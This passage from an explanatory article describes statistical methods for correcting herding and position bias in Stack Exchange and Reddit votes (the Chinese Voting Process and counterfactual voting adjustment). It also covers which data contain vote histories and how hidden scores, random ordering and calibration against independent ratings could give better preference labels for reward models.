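To correct a vote score, a developer has to estimate how people would have voted if they had not seen the earlier votes and the page had not ranked the answers. Very different sequences of votes can produce the same final score, so the score alone isn't enough for this estimate. Stanford's timestamp rule avoids the problem by discarding pairs, and instrumental variables estimate the average bias on a site, but neither gives a corrected score for an individual answer. Some statistical methods do, using the answer's vote history, which is the order in which its votes arrived and the score and rank shown at each vote.

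The simplest of these methods reverses the model that Burghardt and colleagues fitted to choices between two answers. As before, g is the chance of a random guess, t the chance of taking the top answer regardless of quality, and s the share of people who would pick it on its merits. If a site has measured g and t, and P is the share of votes an answer gets while it is on top, then

$$s = \frac{1}{1-t}\left[\frac{P - g/2}{1-g} - t\right]$$

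Suppose the top answer gets 52 percent of the votes, with g = 0.09 and t = 0.2. Then s is 0.40, so most people would prefer the other answer on its merits, and the site should put it first. In simulations, ranking answers this way worked at least as well as ranking them by votes, and often better after 20 to 50 votes. It did about as well or better even when the assumed values of g and t were wrong. But the simulated voters all behaved as the model assumes, and the method handles only two answers.

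### The Chinese Voting Process

*Beyond Exchangeability* (Lee, Jin and Mimno, 2016) introduced the Chinese Voting Process, a model for pages with any number of answers. The name comes from the Chinese restaurant process, a probability model in which each new customer tends to join the table that already has the most people.

In the model, a user first selects an answer to vote on or writes a new one. The chance of selecting an existing answer is proportional to

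$$\left(\frac{1}{1+\text{rank}}\right)^{\tau}$$

where τ measures how much users favour the top of the page. With two answers and τ = 1, 60 percent of voters select the top one. With τ = 2, 69 percent do.

The user then votes up or down. The chance of an upvote is a logistic function of the answer's quality, the shares of upvotes and downvotes it has received, and its length relative to the other answers. Fitting the model to vote histories gives a quality estimate for each answer. The order of the votes matters, unlike in the Pólya urn, where every sequence with the same number of white and black balls is equally likely. A downvote on an answer with only upvotes lowers the quality estimate more than a downvote on an answer with a mixed record, because the voter went against a clear majority.

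Lee and colleagues tested the model on 82 Stack Exchange forums and on reviews of 363 Amazon products. The model predicted the direction of the next vote slightly better than simpler versions did. A version that used only the share of upvotes so far predicted votes better than one that used only the quality term. This doesn't prove that voters followed the earlier votes, since a good answer gets upvotes both early and late. The model's quality estimates matched the tone of the comments beneath an answer more closely than the answer's rank did, with less than half the error on average.

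The model also yields a measure of each community's "conformity", based on the odds that a vote agrees with the majority of earlier votes. Conformity can be high because of herding or because most answers are good, so it is an unreliable way for developers to choose sites with less herding. If 95 percent of votes on a site would be upvotes even without social influence, the odds of agreeing with a positive majority would be 19 to 1.

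### Counterfactual Voting Adjustment

The Chinese Voting Process uses rank to predict which answer a person votes on, but not whether the vote is up or down. *Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms* (Chang Liu, Yixin Wang and Moontae Lee, 2025) uses rank to predict both. Its method, CVA, estimates how people would have voted on an answer if it had appeared at other ranks and with other vote records.

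One correction method starts from a causal graph, a diagram of which variables affect which others. Before reading, a user sees each answer's votes so far, its rank and its length, and these affect which answer the user reads. What the user saw beforehand and what they then read in the answer both shape how good it seems, which determines whether they vote it up or down. That vote changes the vote count the next user sees and may change the answer's rank.

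The method then fits an equation for the chance of an upvote:

$$P(\text{upvote}) = \sigma\left(q + \lambda R + \nu L + \frac{\beta}{1+D}\right)$$

Here q is the answer's quality, R is the share of its earlier votes that were upvotes, L is its relative length and D is its rank, with 1 at the top. The coefficient λ measures herding, β measures the effect of rank, and ν measures how much voters on that question favour longer answers. The fitting procedure penalises large values, which keeps an answer with few votes from getting an extreme quality estimate.

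The last step is to predict the chance of an upvote under many combinations of rank and vote record, and average the predictions. The combinations come from the ranks and records that answers to other questions had at the same stage of voting.

Suppose the steel-wool answer has a quality of 0.5 and appears at the top with 90 percent upvotes, while the vinegar answer has a quality of 0.9 and appears in fourth place with 50 percent upvotes. With λ = 2, β = 1 and length ignored, the chance that the next vote is an upvote is 94 percent for steel wool and 89 percent for vinegar. Averaging each answer over both ranks and both upvote percentages, with all four combinations equally likely, gives 90 percent for steel wool and 93 percent for vinegar, so the corrected label ranks vinegar higher.

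### Two answers with the same total

Liu, Wang and Lee illustrate the correction for herding with two answers that each receive three upvotes and three downvotes. Answer A gets all its upvotes first, while answer B alternates between upvotes and downvotes. Both stay at the top rank, so only the order of the votes differs. The table shows each vote and the share of upvotes before it. As in Lee and colleagues' version of the example, the share includes one imaginary upvote and one imaginary downvote at the start.

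| Vote | A: upvotes so far | A: vote | B: upvotes so far | B: vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | Up | 50% | Up |
| 2 | 67% | Up | 67% | Down |
| 3 | 75% | Up | 50% | Up |
| 4 | 80% | Down | 60% | Down |
| 5 | 67% | Down | 50% | Up |
| 6 | 57% | Down | 57% | Down |

The method ignores each answer's first vote because that voter had no earlier votes to follow. This leaves two upvotes and three downvotes for each answer. But A had averaged 69 percent upvotes before these five votes, compared with 57 percent for B. If people tend to follow the majority, A should have received more upvotes than B. It received the same number, which suggests that it is the worse answer.

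Both answers have a vote score of zero, but their final quality estimates are −0.146 for A and −0.118 for B. With the other terms at zero, these values imply upvote chances of 46.4 and 47.1 percent. A preference label would favour B despite the small difference.

The method drops the first vote, which is odd because herding affects that vote least. The seeded-vote experiments suggest that it would be better to keep the first vote and discount the later ones.

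### Results on 120 Stack Exchange communities

Liu, Wang and Lee applied CVA to the 120 largest Stack Exchange communities, using data up to October 2022. They kept only questions with at least five answers besides the accepted one. They also removed votes that an accepted answer received after its acceptance, because the site had changed its display of accepted answers several times.

The true quality of these answers is unknown, so the researchers used the tone of readers' comments and GPT-4o's ratings of the answers' helpfulness as substitutes. They compared rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. If there are no ties, the share of pairs in the same order is (1 + τ)/2. This makes τ easy to interpret for preference data, because each pair corresponds to a possible label.

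In the politics community, raw vote scores had an agreement of 0.08 with GPT-4o's ratings, which means they put about 54 percent of pairs in the same order as GPT-4o. CVA's corrected estimates had an agreement of 0.26, or about 63 percent of pairs. The older Chinese Voting Process achieved most of this improvement, with an agreement of 0.21, or 61 percent.

| Community | Votes per answer | Raw votes | Chinese Voting Process | CVA |
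|---|---|---|---|---|
| React (part of Stack Overflow) | 20.6 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Politics | 17.1 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Math Meta | 15.6 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Ask Ubuntu | 15.5 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| MathOverflow | 13.7 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Theoretical computer science | 13.5 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Code Golf Meta | 13.3 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Philosophy | 6.5 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

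By this measure, CVA did better than both alternatives in 75 percent of the 120 communities. It beat raw votes in 81 percent, so in about one in five the correction didn't help or made the ranking worse.

The researchers also tested the method on simulated votes. They assigned each answer a random true quality and generated its votes with their own equation, using coefficients learned from real data, so the method's assumptions about how people vote were all correct. In the politics simulation, its agreement with true quality was still only 0.49, compared with 0.38 for raw votes, and it put about a quarter of pairs of answers in the wrong order.

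The philosophy simulation is more discouraging, with 0.36 for CVA and 0.35 for raw votes. Philosophy had the fewest votes per answer of the eight communities, which may explain why the correction helped so little. Ordinary Stack Exchange questions have fewer answers and votes than the ones in this test, so the method will probably help less on them.

### How far to trust the benchmarks

The two substitutes for quality are not independent. One prompt asked GPT-4o to rate the tone of four comments and then to rate the answer's helpfulness "considering all the COMMENTS". An answer with friendly comments could therefore score well on both measures. Commenters could also see the answer's score and position, so herding may affect the comments too.

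The improvement may have another explanation. CVA uses the direction of votes, while a vote score also depends on how many people voted. A reader who finds a mistake may downvote the answer and leave a critical comment, so the share of upvotes might match the tone of the comments better than the vote score does, even without correction for herding. Ranking answers by this share would test the explanation, but Liu, Wang and Lee compare CVA only with raw vote scores and the Chinese Voting Process.

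The low agreement is also hard to interpret. If GPT-4o is a poor judge of answers about politics, even perfectly corrected votes would agree with it only weakly. Asking people to compare a few hundred pairs without seeing the votes would be a better test.

### Good answers and unseen readers

CVA's causal argument assumes that only length affects both an answer's earlier votes and its next vote, but quality obviously does too. Liu, Wang and Lee acknowledge that they assume perceived quality affects the next vote but not previous ones, which can't be literally true. Giving each answer its own quality term reduces the problem, because the method can then compare votes on the same answer as its record and rank change. But when an answer has few votes, the penalty keeps its quality estimate close to zero. The equation may then count some of its real quality as herding, and the correction would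 remove votes the answer deserved.

A more serious problem is that the data include only people who voted. Suppose 1,000 people read the steel-wool answer at the top of the page and 40 upvote it, while 100 people read the vinegar answer below and 12 upvote it. Nobody downvotes either. The vinegar answer gets upvotes from 12 percent of its readers and the steel-wool answer from only 4 percent, but the data used in the equation show 40 upvotes out of 40 votes for steel wool and 12 out of 12 for vinegar.

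The penalty then favours steel wool. With no other terms in the equation, the quality estimate for an answer with n upvotes and no downvotes is the value of q that satisfies

$$\frac{n}{1+e^{q}} = q$$

This gives 2.65 for 40 upvotes and 1.76 for 12. The rank term raises the vinegar answer's score a little, but probably not enough. In the paper's example, an answer with three upvotes gets a quality estimate of 0.486 in second place and 0.466 in first.

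CVA therefore corrects for the effect of rank on the direction of votes, but not for most of the extra votes that an answer gets because more people see it. These extra votes matter a great deal on Stack Exchange, where most votes are upvotes. Correcting for them would require knowing how many people read each answer, which the public data don't include.

Both Lee and colleagues and Liu, Wang and Lee used their estimates to rank answers, not to train reward models. A small change in a ranking could have a large effect on a reward model if it removes a consistent bias, such as a preference for jokes, or almost no effect if it removes random errors. To measure the effect, researchers could train one model on the original labels and another on corrected labels for the same pairs, then test both on independent judgements.

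### Which public data contain vote histories

Stack Exchange is the main public source of vote histories. According to *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems*, its records show the day of each vote, the order in which votes arrived, the answer each was for and whether it was up or down. Researchers can add up the votes in sequence to find each answer's score before each vote, then use the scores to work out the answers' ranks.

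The records omit the hour of each vote, so researchers can't always tell which answers were visible at the time. *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases* assumes that people voted at the end of the day. This assumption is probably least accurate on a question's first day, when new answers appear quickly and early votes have the most influence. The records also omit the author's reputation at the time of each vote, so Dev and colleagues used the reputation and badges the author had earned before posting the answer.

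*Averaging Gone Wrong* explains that Reddit's public interface provides only the total for each post or comment, not the times of individual votes. Methods that need a vote history therefore can't correct the Reddit labels in Stanford's datasets. Researchers can record scores repeatedly while people are voting. Stoddard did this every ten minutes, and Lee and colleagues used daily records for Amazon. But a Reddit score that rises by 3 between two readings may reflect three upvotes, or five upvotes and two downvotes. It is also too late to do this for old threads.

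Stack Exchange released its data on the Internet Archive under an open licence until April 2024. In July of that year, it announced that people who download the data must agree not to use it to train a large language model, according to heise's *Stack Exchange restricts data access for generative AI*. Most reward models are built on language models, so this condition probably covers them.

Volunteers still publish unofficial copies, such as Stack Exchange Community's *Stack Exchange Data Dump 2025-12-31* (2025). According to its description, Stack Exchange began adding false data to its releases in June 2025, but the December release did not appear to contain any. Anyone using the affected releases has to filter out the false entries.

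### Hiding scores for a time

Forums could also prevent some herding by hiding scores while people vote. Since 2013, Reddit has let moderators hide the score of each new comment for up to a day. *How Collaborative Filtering Shapes Discussion on Reddit* (Tausczik and Cupani, 2020) studied 226 subreddits about software development and data science, 34 of which used this option. Half of these 34 hid scores for an hour or less.

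The researchers matched the 34 subreddits with 34 similar ones that showed scores, and compared the replies to their posts.

| | Scores visible | Scores hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Posts with at least one reply | 71% | 80% |
| Replies with links, per post | 0.92 | 1.07 |
| Poor-quality replies, per post | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Blocks of code in replies, per post | 0.24 | 0.14 |

Tausczik and Cupani suggest that people are more willing to join a discussion when scores are hidden, but have less reason to put effort into a reply when nobody can see how well it did. Hiding scores could therefore make training data worse, because replies that take effort, such as worked code examples, may be what a reward model should learn to prefer.

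The moderators chose whether to hide scores, so the subreddits may differ in ways that the matching missed. The measure of poor quality is also a problem because it counts replies with a score of 0 or less, along with those that moderators deleted. If hiding scores makes people more willing to downvote, more replies can fall to 0 or below even though the replies are no worse.

The study did not measure whether votes became more accurate. Users could still sort comments by score, so they could tell which comments scored higher, but not by how much. Hiding scores therefore leaves position bias, reputation bias and some herding in place.

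It is also unclear whether an hour is long enough. A site could instead hide scores until an item has enough votes, as Burghardt and colleagues suggest. The majority of 21 independent votes, for example, is much more reliable than the first vote alone, so herding after that point would more often increase the lead of the better answer. However, many answers never get 21 votes.

Dev and colleagues propose hiding scores until a person has voted, or delaying the vote, but say the effects of both need further research.

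### Random ordering

If a site shows answers in a new random order to each visitor, every answer has the same chance of being on top. In the earlier example, where two equally good answers got about 100 and 50 upvotes because of their positions, each would get about 75. This removes position bias on average without having to estimate how many people read each answer. It doesn't remove herding if visitors can see the scores, or reputation bias if they can see the authors' names and badges.

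Reddit's contest mode orders comments randomly, hides their scores and collapses replies by default, according to *Contest Mode*, a discussion on the forum of the software project Discourse. Votes from contest-mode threads should be closer to independent judgements than ordinary Reddit votes. But people use the mode for competitions and collecting suggestions, so the threads may not contain many answers to questions.

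When votes are hidden, readers have to look through weak answers to find good ones. In the teaching experiment by Celis and colleagues, people reported learning less from explanations chosen with hidden scores and random ordering, which suggests that this can matter. The two voting methods chose similar explanations in the programming course, probably because only a few were good. Their choices differed more in the art course, which had many good explanations. Hiding votes may therefore make the most difference when several answers are worth choosing, which is also when herding is most likely to reverse a label.

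A site could limit the drawbacks of randomising the order by doing it only for answers with few votes, as Burghardt and colleagues suggest, or only for a small share of visitors. Stack Exchange already lists answers with equal scores in random order. A dataset builder could therefore use the vote histories to select votes cast while two answers were tied and equally likely to appear first. These votes would still contain reputation bias, and there would be far fewer of them.

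### Calibrating votes with independent ratings

For old threads, developers can ask new people to judge a random sample of the pairs without seeing scores, ranks or authors. Developers can then measure how often these independent readers agree with the vote label and apply that rate to similar pairs outside the sample.

For example, suppose independent readers agree with 90 percent of labels when one answer has at least five times the other's score, but with only 55 percent when the scores are close. If c is the rate for a given kind of pair and A is the answer with the higher score, the training loss becomes

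$$\text{loss} = -c\log\sigma(r_A-r_B) - (1-c)\log\sigma(r_B-r_A)$$

For a single pair, this loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of c. The reward gap is then about 2.2 for the pair with very different scores and 0.2 for the close pair. The ordinary loss would keep widening both gaps.

The closest existing example of such a sample is the set of 400 image pairs from GuessTheKarma, where agreement depended on how far apart the scores were. But nobody used the game to correct training labels, and it left out pairs in which both images had low scores, so its data couldn't be used to calibrate labels for those pairs.

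A sample of 400 pairs gives an overall agreement rate to within about 5 percentage points. If a developer divides it into eight groups by score ratio and subreddit, the margin of error in each group is about 13 points. Getting every group to within 5 points would take about 2,700 pairs. One judgement per pair is enough, because the aim is to measure how often an individual reader agrees with the labels, not to determine the correct label for each pair. At $2 to $5 per comparison, the 2,700 pairs would cost about $5,400 to $13,500, much less than labelling millions of pairs.

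The groups have to separate the answers that herding favours from the rest. If herding favours jokes over careful answers, a sample grouped only by score would show that some labels are unreliable, but the calibrated labels could still favour jokes. Grouping by type of answer would reveal the problem, but only if the developer thought to do it. A more flexible approach is to train a reward model on votes first and on independent judgements afterwards, as the WorldPM team did with other preference datasets. The model can then use the text of the answers to learn where votes and independent judgements disagree. This needs more judgements, made by people who can tell which answer is right. Independent raters who know nothing about rust may agree on the wrong way to clean the pan.
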